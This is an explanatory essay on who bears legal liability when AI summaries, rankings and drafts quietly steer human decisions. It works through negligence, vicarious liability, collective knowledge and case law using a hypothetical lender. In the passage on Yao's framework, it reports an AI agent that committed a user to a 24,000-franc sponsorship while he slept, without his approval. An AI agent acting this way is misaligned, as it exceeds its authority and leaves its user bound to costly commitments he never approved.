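# Who is accountable when AI systems quietly shape harmful decisions

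## How AI shapes decisions it does not make, and what a liability claim must prove

Liability law determines who must pay for a harm and, in the gravest cases, whom the state may punish. AI can cause harm by acting alone, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian. In much office use, however, an AI system summarises a file, ranks candidates, drafts a letter or recommends an answer, and then a person reads the output and signs the decision. If the decision is wrong and harms somebody, the person who signed it appears responsible, but may have had no idea that the output influenced the choice.

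Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026. Frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, though most notice no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). People search to gather the material for a decision and write to put it into words, so a change in either step can alter the outcome even if deciding feels the same as before.

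Quiet influence occurs when AI output affects a human decision and those involved do not notice or record the effect. Courts have older doctrines for wrongs committed within organisations. Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, courts treat an organisation as knowing everything its employees separately know. Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true, and courts treat it as knowledge. All of these doctrines were developed for human staff, and it is not obvious how far they apply when the harm began in software.

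### Steering without deciding

A summary influences its reader's judgment by what it leaves out. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on financial documents in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*. They had an AI model shorten each of 300 management commentaries, taken from the quarterly reports of large American companies, to about 4% of its length. Other models read the full commentary and judged whether the outlook for an investor was bad, neutral or good. Their judgment changed in 7.0% of cases when they read the full commentary a second time, compared with 31.5% when they read the summary instead.

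A summary could flip a verdict without containing anything false. Caveats, comparisons and other qualifying facts made up 25% of the original commentaries but only 9% of the summaries, which mostly kept the headline results. When the researchers restored the missing qualifications to summaries that had flipped a verdict, the original verdict returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts instead. Some models' summaries made verdicts more pessimistic and others' made them more optimistic, so a firm that chooses a supplier is also choosing the direction of the error, probably without knowing which direction it is.

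The readers in that study were AI models. An experienced human analyst might sense that something was missing, but could not weigh a caveat they never saw. The problem is not new. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) tested smaller and older models and found that about one summary in five changed the tone of its source.

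Omissions can also affect some groups more than others. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each, changing only the sex. Summaries generated by Google's Gemma included more about physical and mental health for men and understated women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Both models date from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to products on sale now, but the method is more instructive. Rickman could detect the difference only by comparing summaries of two versions of the same person's record, which a social worker with one summary of one client cannot do.

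A ranking can influence a decision through its order alone, even if it describes every item accurately. Researchers have long known from eye-tracking and click records of web searches that people favour whatever is near the top of a list. In an experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people favoured certain positions even when the order was random, and more strongly than most of the AI agents did. If a reader stops before reaching the candidate placed fortieth, nobody has rejected that candidate, and there may be no decision on record to complain about.

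AI drafts influence the people who edit them through their wording. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners correcting AI drafts of audio description, the spoken account of a video's images for blind viewers. One draft mentioned chili sauce, a detail the model had taken from the video's YouTube description, which the editors could not see. The video showed only a red sauce. One participant rewrote the sentence thoroughly but changed the chili sauce to ketchup, still naming a sauce that the video did not identify. Most editors left some subtle errors in place.

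*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to compare the AI-drafted replies to patients that staff used with those they discarded. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, against 0.69 for the discarded ones, so human selection did some good. But a few subtle faults, including failures to refer a patient for more urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts. These differences of about one percentage point are weak evidence, since staff used only 132 drafts, but they fit the earlier pattern of people catching errors that are conspicuous and easy to check.

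Once someone has reworked a draft, its origin also becomes harder to see. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who accept an AI suggestion and then personalise it keep the system's framing but express it through their own tone and experience. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, thinks few people realise this kind of steering is happening, and calls it "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. To an investigator who later reads the finished letter, all of it appears to be written by a person.

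A default recommendation is the most open form of steering, since the reader can see that the system is recommending an answer. It is still powerful because readers can usually accept it with a click but need a reason to reject it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring study in which people followed a racially biased system's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

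In a real office, these mechanisms occur together. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters, who overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. Yet they described AI systems that wrote the job description, interview questions and scoring guide, then summarised the interview. Full transcripts existed, but one recruiter said "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them". Another "almost blindly" advanced the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved, but still felt in control because the responsibility was the recruiter's own. The study relied on a small group of volunteers recalling their own habits, so it cannot establish how common this pattern is. It does show that recruiters can sincerely say they made a decision even when AI heavily steered it.

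A small bias becomes a large harm when it is repeated across many decisions. Human decision-makers also err, but some of their mistakes cancel out because some officers are strict and others lenient. When everyone in a department reads summaries from the same model, the summaries push them all in the same direction, so a single purchase can bias decisions across an organisation. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem across whole economies, where a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it.

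### What a claim must prove

Four parties matter: the developer, which builds or supplies the AI system; the deployer, an organisation such as a lender or employer that uses the system in its own work; the employee who formally takes the decision; and the person harmed by it. The harmed person often has no contract with the developer and may never have heard of it.

In a civil case the person harmed sues, usually for money. The commonest ground is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to establish several things, and losing on any one of them loses the case:

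- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant some legal obligation of care. Nobody doubts this between a driver and a pedestrian. For purely financial losses between strangers, courts are much more reluctant, and claimants often need a statute on credit, employment or discrimination to supply the obligation.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that obligation. In negligence the yardstick is what a reasonable person or organisation would have done in the same position, so an honest mistake can be a breach and a bad outcome alone is not.
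- **Causation.** The breach produced the harm. The usual starting point is but-for causation: would the harm have happened without the defendant's conduct? Courts also refuse liability where the link is real but too remote.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss of a kind for which the law gives a remedy.

Some claims require a particular state of mind, either instead of breach or in addition to it. The standard example is fraud, where the claimant must show that the defendant made a false statement and either knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. American lawyers call this mental element scienter, which covers knowledge, intent and recklessness. Under strict liability, the claimant need not prove fault but must still prove causation and damage. In a claim about quiet AI influence, this means proving that the AI output changed the decision.

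The state brings criminal cases, which can end in a fine or imprisonment. A prosecutor must prove the facts beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant generally has to show only that they are more likely than not. Most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind. A company has no mind of its own, so a prosecutor must attribute an employee's state of mind to it or rely on a doctrine that permits a substitute. In many countries, regulators can also seek civil penalties without a criminal trial.

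Liability also serves two purposes that people easily confuse. It compensates victims, which requires working out how much they lost and who should pay, and it deters future harm if the prospect of paying gives organisations a reason to take care. Either can happen without the other. If an insurer pays every claim and never raises the premium, the victims recover their money but the company has little reason to change. A fine that goes to the treasury may make the company more careful, but the victims get nothing.

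Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing liability rules are adequate for AI, because a harm is often difficult to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. They also observe that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm from AI's quiet influence on decisions can easily be all three.

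### The lender

A hypothetical lender handles 50,000 loan applications a year. Its loan officers used to read the full file, but now they read an AI summary before approving or refusing a loan. Banks are moving in this direction. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) presents a prototype at Erste Bank that checks corporate loan applications against the bank's lending policies and flags exceptions and missing information.

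After the invented lender adopts the summaries, refusals rise from 10% of applications to 12%, or from 5,000 a year to 6,000. Assume that the applicants are no riskier than before and that the additional 1,000 refusals are wrongful, meaning the lender would have approved those applications if its officers had seen the whole file. Each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $3,000, so the harm comes to $3 million a year. All of these numbers are illustrative.

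Different people hold the relevant facts. An analyst who tracks the lender's figures sees that refusals have risen but does not know why. A purchasing manager who dealt with the developer knows that the summaries omit some income but does not follow the refusal rate. The loan officers know neither fact, and they refuse applicants whose income looks too low, as the lending policy requires. A director could order a comparison, in which officers would decide a sample of cases from the full files and the lender would compare the results with the decisions made from summaries, but declines. It is not known what the director suspected at the time, and some of the law depends on it.

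Each of these episodes looks minor on its own. An officer who decides fifty applications a week now refuses six instead of five, a change anyone would attribute to chance. Every line of the summary the officer reads may be accurate. The purchasing manager accepted a limitation in a product, as purchasing managers do every day. The analyst saw a change of two percentage points, which a weaker economy could easily explain. Even the director's refusal resembles an ordinary spending decision.

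To show carelessness, a lawyer for one of the refused applicants needs to identify somebody who ought to have acted differently, but each person involved can say that they lacked a fact only a colleague had. A claim that requires knowledge is harder still, since no single employee knew both that the summaries were defective and that refusals were rising. Causation is also hard to prove, because 5,000 of the applicants would have been refused anyway and nothing in a given file shows that its applicant was one of the other thousand. Unless many applicants could sue together, a loss of $3,000 would rarely cover the cost of finding out. An applicant would also have to suspect a problem first, and nothing in a refusal letter with an officer's name on it indicates that the officer never saw part of the applicant's income.

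## Holding employers liable for their staff, and treating AI like staff

A lawyer for the refused applicants does not need to prove that a director was at fault. Employers have long been liable for wrongs by their staff that managers never heard about, and an organisation can also be liable for its own carelessness. Several scholars think these two kinds of liability already cover most of the harm that AI does. Their case is strong where software answers a customer or drives a car, but weaker where it only shapes what an employee reads.

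### An employee, a wrong and the course of work

Reyes (2023) explains that respondeat superior applies only if the person who committed the tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) was an employee. The claimant must also show that the employee committed the tort and did so in the course of their work.

Whether somebody is an employee depends mainly on control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a digest of American case law that judges often follow, defines an employee as an agent whose employer "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" of the work. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) emphasises that the right is enough even if the employer rarely uses it, so a clerk whose supervisor never checks the files is still an employee. An independent contractor decides how to do the job, and the client is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. Ride-hailing companies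 therefore write into their agreements that their drivers are contractors, and a pedestrian injured by such a driver may first have to argue that the driver is an employee.

The employee must also have committed a complete wrong. If a delivery driver was watching the road and braked at once when a child ran out, the driver was not negligent, so the employer is not liable either. Lawyers can often take this requirement for granted because somebody was careless in most accidents, but it causes most of the difficulty in applying the rule to AI.

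Courts interpret the course of work broadly. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, notes that American courts hold companies liable even when the employee disobeyed orders or acted only in small part to benefit the company. The employer is not liable if the employee abandoned the job for personal purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. A driver who stops for coffee on a delivery round is still at work, but one who takes the van away for the weekend is not.

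The claimant does not have to show that a manager knew anything. The employer's liability follows from the employee's wrong, so careful recruitment, good training and the board's ignorance are no defence. Diamantis gives the usual justification, which is that companies control their staff, benefit from their work and are best placed to prevent misconduct. Critics reply that the rule is too broad, since it punishes companies for wayward employees and pushes them into wasteful compliance. That breadth is useful to people whose loss went unnoticed at the top of an organisation.

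The doctrine also covers software that people misuse on purpose. Diamantis describes retailers who agreed to match each other's prices for posters on Amazon Marketplace and programmed their pricing algorithms to do so. The algorithms then largely carried out the scheme on their own. American prosecutors could use ordinary criminal law because employees had designed the algorithms to collude, and respondeat superior made the retailers liable for that wrong.

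### The organisation's own carelessness

A claimant can also accuse the organisation itself of negligence. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes a negligence claim against AI users as one that would hold them at fault for carelessly using systems that others trained. A jury usually decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. An organisation could be careless by buying a product without asking what it leaves out, using it without testing it first, or never checking its output. It could be negligent in any of these ways even if the employee who signed the decision did nothing wrong.

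American judges sometimes express the standard with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Juries seldom do the arithmetic, but the formula shows why it is hard to justify skipping a cheap test of a tool that affects thousands of people.

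Defendants will answer that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article first published in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that courts should not accept this defence merely because the exact path to an injury was novel, complex or obscure. The article concerns autonomous AI agents that cause personal injury, but its argument is even easier to accept for AI summaries, because a lender can foresee that a shortened file will sometimes lack something important without predicting which sentence will be left out.

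Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues more broadly that AI requires some targeted changes to tort law but no fundamental overhaul. Many scholars assume that AI is uniquely disruptive because it is opaque and unpredictable, but Herbosch replies that courts met similar problems long ago. In medical malpractice, for instance, it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient, and judges have developed ways of handling that uncertainty.

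### What courts have decided so far

The early cases mostly support the optimists. Petrin (2026) surveyed them in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* and found that courts examine how the organisation designed and controlled the AI system, managed its risks and delegated decisions to it, rather than whether the system itself did wrong.

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a British Columbia tribunal in 2024. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim the bereavement discount after their trip. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) notes that the ground was negligent misrepresentation,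 which means carelessly giving false information to somebody who reasonably relies on it. Moffatt did not have to identify a careless employee. The case is a useful illustration but a weak precedent, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts.

Petrin groups *Moffatt* with other disputes about AI as a source of information. In one, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT produced allegedly defamatory statements. Courts have considered what warnings and precautions developers provided, and have not held them liable simply for releasing a system they know can err.

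In other cases, claimants have argued that a company created a risk by releasing an AI system. A US federal court allowed such a claim to proceed against Character Technologies and Google over a chatbot that had allegedly led a child to suicide, and the parties later settled. Courts have also rejected early attempts to dismiss claims about social media algorithms and self-driving cars.

Petrin's last group concerns AI to which somebody has delegated a decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a sentencing algorithm provided that it only advised them and they made the decision themselves. An Australian court made similar comments in 2026 about company managers who use AI. In the American hiring case *Mobley v. Workday*, a judge has let job applicants pursue claims against a software vendor. The condition in *Loomis* gives little protection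 against quiet influence, because a loan officer who reads an incomplete summary and then honestly exercises judgment still satisfies it.

Petrin concludes from this record that existing tools are "largely sufficient" and that true gaps in accountability are "possible but likely rare". He identifies two. In one, everybody behind the AI took reasonable care and an unforeseeable harm happened anyway. In the other, the offence requires a specific intention or knowledge that no person or company had.

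The survey supports the claim that courts can deal with AI once a claimant points to it. It is weaker evidence of how often gaps occur, because it covers only disputes that somebody brought. Moffatt had talked to the chatbot, and the child's family knew which app was on the phone. The lender's refused applicants, however, have no reason to mention AI, so their cases will not appear in any survey of AI litigation.

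### The officers and their summaries

The lender's officers are plainly employees, and they refused the applicants in the course of their work, but it is harder to show that they did anything wrong. An officer who noticed that income was missing and carried on anyway would have been careless. However, an officer who read a plausible summary and applied the lending policy correctly has probably acted as any reasonable officer would. If so, there is no wrong for respondeat superior to attribute to the lender. Diamantis argues more generally that machine-learning systems can do harm without any human misconduct, while the doctrine works only by attributing human misconduct to a company.

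Suppose instead that a junior clerk had written the summaries and had carelessly left out some applicants' income. The officers would be just as blameless, but the applicants' lawyer could point to an employee who had done the job badly. When the lender replaces the clerk with software, the omission and the loss are the same, but no employee has done anything wrong. As Petrin explains, agency law generally recognises only humans and legal entities, such as companies, as agents. It classes a computer program as an instrumentality, a means through which somebody else acts.

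The people who built the software work for the developer, so the lender is not liable for them as an employer, as it would be for the clerk. Diamantis adds that large teams build advanced systems, and that each programmer's contribution may be necessary for the fault but not enough to cause it alone.

A good lawyer would focus on the purchasing manager, who knew that the summaries omitted some income and could have warned the loan officers in one email. Even without seeing the refusal rate, the manager could have realised that an officer who cannot see an applicant's income may refuse the loan. If staying silent was careless, the lender would be liable even if its directors knew nothing, because the manager was an employee acting in the course of work. Much depends on what the developer disclosed. A clear statement that the product ignores rental income is much better evidence than a general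 caution that summaries may be incomplete.

The lawyer could also accuse the lender of failing to test. Suppose the comparison the director declined would have covered 2,000 applications, and each extra reading of a full file costs $50 of an officer's time. The test would cost $100,000, while the summaries do $3 million of harm a year. By Hand's formula, skipping the test was careless if the chance of a fault this serious was more than one in thirty, assuming the test would have revealed the fault and the lender would have fixed it.

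A test of that size probably would have revealed it. Among 2,000 applications, the summaries produce about 40 extra refusals. If two officers reading the same full file would disagree 7% of the time, random disagreement would typically shift the result by about 13 refusals in either direction, so an excess of 40 would stand out. With only 500 applications, the expected excess is 10 and the typical random shift is about 7, which would leave the lender unsure. A deployer that runs a token test may therefore learn nothing and still look diligent.

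On these facts, direct negligence fills much of the gap. The developer had warned the lender, refusals had risen, and the lender could afford to test the product. But small changes to the facts would weaken the claim. Suppose the lender had tested the product properly before adopting it and found no problem, and the developer then updated the underlying model. For some months the lender might reasonably rely on the old test, and applicants refused in that time would have no one negligent at the lender to sue. This is the first of Petrin's two gaps. It may be more common in offices than he expects, because errors there can continue for a long time without anyone hearing a complaint.

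Even if the lender was careless, the applicants would probably need a statute that imposes a duty of care, because their loss is purely financial. According to Petrin, courts in Canada and the United Kingdom generally hold a company liable only by attributing a particular person's wrong to it. A claimant there who complains that "the lender" failed to test must still identify someone inside it who was at fault. Some American courts have gone further by combining what different employees did or knew. Petrin, in *Corporate Accountability for AI*, favours moving in that direction, with duties of care that belong to the organisation as a whole.

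Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for defective products without proof of carelessness, is a poor substitute. Diamantis notes that software a bank develops for its own lending decisions may not legally be a product. The traditional American rule covers physical harm to a product's users or consumers, whereas a person refused a loan has suffered no physical harm and is, in Diamantis's phrase, a hopeful consumer of loans and not of lending platforms.

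### Treating software as an employee

Diamantis would remove the legal difference between the clerk and the software. *Algorithms Acting Badly* attributes an algorithm's harm to a company only if the company both controls the algorithm and benefits from it, because he considers either test alone too broad. His *Employed Algorithms* (2022) develops this idea into a model of employment, in which a company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The company is then liable for harm the algorithm causes, just as if a human employee had caused it.

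Under this proposal, a company would lose the liability advantage it gains by automating a job. Diamantis says some corporations have already noticed this advantage and are automating to limit their liability. The software would not become a legal person, so nobody would sue it and it would need no money of its own.

The lender clearly benefits from the summaries, but its control over the product is more doubtful. It cannot retrain a product it bought from a developer, though it can change some settings, audit the output, tell officers to check the full file, or stop using the product. Chang argues that powers like these are enough to make a hiring-software vendor the agent of the employer that uses its product. But the agent there is a company, and Chang's aim is to make that company itself liable under discrimination law. Employment usually requires more control. A federal appeals court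 that Chang cites described the control that turns an agent into an employee as "much more significant and intrusive".

How much the proposal achieves therefore depends on what "substantial control" means. The rule would miss much of the AI used in offices if deployers were held not to control products they buy from outside developers, but it would cover even spreadsheets if being able to switch a product off counted as control. A sensible middle position would be that deployers have substantial control when they can inspect and correct the output, as the lender can because it still holds the full files.

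An employment rule less obviously covers software that only influences a person. Diamantis's leading examples are discriminatory lending, stock manipulation, price collusion and traffic deaths, in which the algorithm often acts directly. But human employees frequently do harm by giving bad information to the colleague who makes the decision. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors hostile to an employee's military service made accusations against him, and a different manager dismissed him. The US Supreme Court held that the manager's own judgment did not necessarily break the link between the supervisors' bias and the dismissal. Chang relies on the case to argue that a human's final say does not excuse a biased recommendation.

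*Staub* only partly helps the lender's applicants. It confirms that harm can pass through an honest decision-maker, but the supervisors in that case wanted the employee gone, while no motive lies behind a summary that omits income. Diamantis has suggested elsewhere that courts could infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, whether by people or algorithms. A thousand wrongful refusals are a pattern, but they look like poor work rather than malice.

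Chang also proposes a test for software that recommends and leaves the decision to a person. The vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never reject the recommendation, because it then carries as much weight as an automatic decision, but not if they treat it as one consideration among several. This test works well for the recruiter who "almost blindly" advanced the candidates an AI agent had approved, but badly for summaries. The lender's officers really weigh the evidence and reach their own conclusions, and a summary gives them no recommendation to reject, so a lawyer could not count how often they overrode the AI.

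In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis says that proposals like his own should produce good outcomes, have a realistic chance of adoption and promote programming values such as explainability. He finds that most available models fail by these criteria. The employee model does well on outcomes because it gives victims an identifiable defendant and companies a reason to monitor their algorithms. Its chance of adoption is uncertain. Diamantis argues that judges created the rules of corporate liability and could extend them without waiting for legislators, but Petrin sees no sign that courts or legislatures are inclined to do so. The model's effect on explainability is mixed. Deployers would have a reason to prefer systems whose errors they can trace, but an applicant would still have to explain what the software did wrong.

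### When is a summary negligent?

Employers are liable for an employee's wrongs, but not for every bad result of an employee's work. If courts treated software as an employee, they would need a way to distinguish negligent output from unlucky output. Petrin objects to the whole idea on this ground, since nobody has established what it would mean for an AI system to satisfy the elements of a wrong.

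In *Reasonable AI* (2025), Diamantis proposes calling an algorithm negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. He thinks comparing AI only with people would often set too low a standard, because machines can and should do better at many tasks. Comparing it only with other AI is often impossible because there are too few similar systems.

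Suppose lenders in some country decide a million applications a year. Officers with full files decide 900,000 of them and wrongly refuse 1%, or 9,000 people. Officers with AI summaries decide the other 100,000 and wrongly refuse 2%, or 2,000 people. The combined rate is 11,000 in a million, or 1.1%, so the summaries count as negligent because their 2% rate is higher.

This standard suits quiet influence better than the usual inquiry into a single decision, because the applicants' lawyer needs only the two rates. No individual file has to look wrong, and nobody has to know why the software left something out.

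Judging AI by its average safety can leave some victims without compensation. Diamantis accepted this consequence in a 2024 interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*. Under this rule, the maker of a self-driving car that causes fewer accidents than the current baseline would not be liable even when the car malfunctions and kills someone. He defends the rule because it encourages companies to release only AI that makes people safer overall. Strict liability would compensate more victims, but he thinks it would also discourage useful innovation.

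The baseline can also become more lenient. Suppose AI summaries spread because they are cheap, until officers use them for 900,000 applications and read the full file for only 100,000. If the error rates stay the same, the combined rate rises to 1.9%. A new product that causes wrongful refusals in 1.8% of cases would now count as reasonable, although it does almost twice as much harm as an officer who reads the full file. Diamantis expects the standard to become more demanding as AI improves. That is plausible for cars, whose crashes are visible and embarrassing, but less certain for summaries, which a lender may buy for their speed without learning their error rate.

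Measurement is a more immediate obstacle. Nobody counts wrongful refusals of credit the way police and insurers count car accidents. Estimating them means comparing decisions made from summaries with decisions made from full files, which usually only the deployer can do. There is also some doubt about what to count, because the software only writes the summary and the officer makes the decision. The meaningful error rate is that of the officer and the software working together.

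### Judging the officer and the software together

*Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) starts from the combination of human and AI. A business must carefully select, instruct and supervise its staff, and in principle it must do the same for its technical devices, including AI. Mayrhofer adds that it must also coordinate the two. The business can therefore be at fault even when the person is competent and the AI is not defective, for example if an officer wrongly believes that a useful AI summary is complete.

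Germany's Federal Court of Justice limits this duty to what is "possible" and "reasonable", and does not expect people to prevent every risk. Mayrhofer uses research from outside law to work out what these terms require, including studies of people who rely too much on AI and of people who distrust it too much. Distrust matters too, because an officer who ignored accurate summaries could also harm applicants. For the lender, reasonable coordination might include telling officers what the summaries omit and requiring them to open the full file before refusing anyone for low income. That requirement would affect only a minority of applications and would address the exact fault.

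The employee analogy is less useful in some countries, such as Germany. A German employer is liable for harm caused by an assistant only if the employer was itself at fault, so Mayrhofer notes that treating AI as an assistant would not create automatic liability. It might still help claimants, because German law presumes that the employer breached its duty unless the employer proves otherwise. French law is stricter towards employers, and their own fault matters less there.

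Mayrhofer's approach has an advantage over the employee model when AI's influence is quiet, because a court can ask whether the business arranged the work sensibly without deciding whether the software "acted" or was negligent. Its weakness, shared by all direct negligence claims, is that a business that took every reasonable step owes nothing, even if its AI did harm. Diamantis's model would have the same weakness if courts combined it with his negligence standard, although they would then examine the software's error rate rather than the company's efforts.

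*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) sorts cases by the relationship between the user and the AI. When a person controls each step and the AI returns a limited result, the AI is a tool, and ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. When the two plan together, liability depends on who controlled what. The user may set a goal and let the AI choose the means, as a client leaves the method to a contractor, or the AI may supply advice that a person carries out, in which case the person must question it as a professional would question a consultant. An AI may also drift away from anything the user authorised. Yao compares this to an employee's frolic, so liability moves from the user to the developer.

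In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao treats this as joint planning, because the sponsorship was a means to the goal he had set, and asks whether the system gave him a real chance to approve such a large commitment. The framework works well for this kind of case because one can see when the AI exceeded its instructions.

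A loan summary has no such moment. The officer supplies a file, the software returns a page, and the officer decides, which looks like tool use. If a court classifies it that way, product liability applies, which gives refused applicants little protection. A court might instead treat the summary as professional advice. Yao would then require the developer to disclose the summary's sources and uncertainty, and would consider a claim of negligent misrepresentation if the developer concealed them. But that claim normally protects the person who relied on false information. Here the officer relied on the summary but the applicant suffered the loss, and the summary may have contained nothing false.

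The comparison with a frolic also suggests an objection to Diamantis. If software were an employee, a deployer could argue that any surprising output fell outside the scope of its employment. California already bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy alone as a defence. Even without such a law, the argument should fail against the lender's applicants, because the software was doing the job the lender gave it, summarising loan files, but doing it badly, and employers are liable for staff who do their jobs badly.

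Yao would have courts settle these questions from detailed logs of what the user asked and what the AI did. If a company that controls the logs fails to keep them, a judge could count the missing records against it. Yao acknowledges that the company most likely to face liability often controls the evidence, and that nobody has tested the framework against decided cases. In cases of quiet influence, even a complete log of the full file, the shortened version and when the officer opened it would not show what the officer would have decided after reading the rest.

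## Adding together what different parts of an organisation know

A negligence claim can succeed against an organisation that didn't know about a problem but should have. A claim that requires knowledge is harder to bring against the lender, because the analyst knew about the rise in refusals and the purchasing manager knew about the missing income, but nobody knew both. A court can combine the two facts under the doctrine of collective knowledge. American courts disagree about when they may do this, and they developed the doctrine for facts known to employees, before companies used software to read files.

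### Thirty-one cash withdrawals

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough visited the same branch of the Bank of New England 31 times. Each time, he handed a teller two to four cheques made out to cash, each for less than $10,000, and received a single sum of more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

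Prosecutors charged McDonough, the bank and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. McDonough and both tellers were acquitted. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts of willfully failing to report, and the First Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987).

The trial judge had given the jury two ways to find that the bank knew about its duty. The first was the ordinary rule that the bank knew whatever any one employee learned in the course of work. The second was to add up what different employees knew. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, then "the bank knows them all", even if no single employee understood the whole requirement.

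To convict the bank, jurors had to find that it had broken the law willfully as well as knowingly. The judge again gave them two ways to do so. They could find that an employee had acted willfully, or that the bank's failure to report resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". To assess indifference, jurors were to consider how the bank informed staff of the law, checked that they complied and responded to warnings. The jury could therefore convict the bank even if it acquitted the tellers.

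The bank objected that a jury could now convict it for carelessly maintaining poor internal communications. The First Circuit replied that large companies divide work and knowledge into small components. If courts considered each component separately, a company could escape liability because no individual knew enough to understand what was happening. The judges therefore called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". Without it, a company would be safer from prosecution if it kept its staff from sharing information.

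The case is famous for adding together what different employees knew, but the evidence hardly required it. Both head tellers knew about McDonough's withdrawals and about the duty to report. Another teller testified that Murphy knew these withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately did not file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". A memo had told branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions that exceeded $10,000 in a day, and an auditor had discussed the rule with both head tellers. Staff suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker trying to avoid the reports. The decision is strong authority for instructing a jury to combine employees' knowledge, but it does not show that a jury would convict a company whose employees each knew only a fragment.

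### Courts that refuse to add

The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a similar instruction in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired the company (SAIC) to advise on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. SAIC promised it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for companies on a project to recycle such material. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which imposes triple damages on contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment. A jury found SAIC had submitted sixty false claims, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million.

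The trial judge had told jurors to combine what SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jurors could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial on these claims. Under that instruction, the jury could have found against SAIC even if nobody there knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The judges thought this amounted to negligence, which Congress had deliberately left out of the Act.

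The Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. According to the D.C. Circuit, that definition already covers companies that divide up information. A claimant who proves that a company's structure kept it from learning the truth may be able to show recklessness or deliberate ignorance, but without proof of either, the company is not liable. The court also distinguished the Bank of New England case, which it read as one where specific employees had the guilty intent. That reading fairly describes the evidence about Murphy, but the jury could also have convicted the bank on organisational indifference alone.

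Courts have split in a similar way over securities fraud, where shareholders must prove that a company made a misleading statement with a guilty state of mind, known as scienter. In *Gutter v. DuPont* (2000), a federal trial court in Florida accepted that shareholders could combine the knowledge of several employees. Appeals courts have generally been more cautious. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked for scienter in the individual officials who made, approved or contributed to the statement.

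The Seventh Circuit took a middle position in the *Tellabs* litigation in 2008. It said that a false statement by a large company may result from a series of acts by people who did not intend to deceive anybody. But if General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, somebody senior enough to know the announcement was false must have seen it, so shareholders could establish scienter without naming that person. This is sometimes called collective scienter, but the court infers that at least one person knew the whole truth rather than combining what different people knew.

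A California appeals court went further in *Romo v. Ford* (2002), after a Ford Bronco rolled over and killed three members of a family. To win punitive damages, the family had to prove that Ford's managers had acted with malice, which in California includes conscious disregard for safety. The court held that the family did not have to show which manager or committee had acted with malice, because Ford could not use layers of management to protect itself. The award later fell from $290 million to about $24 million on other grounds.

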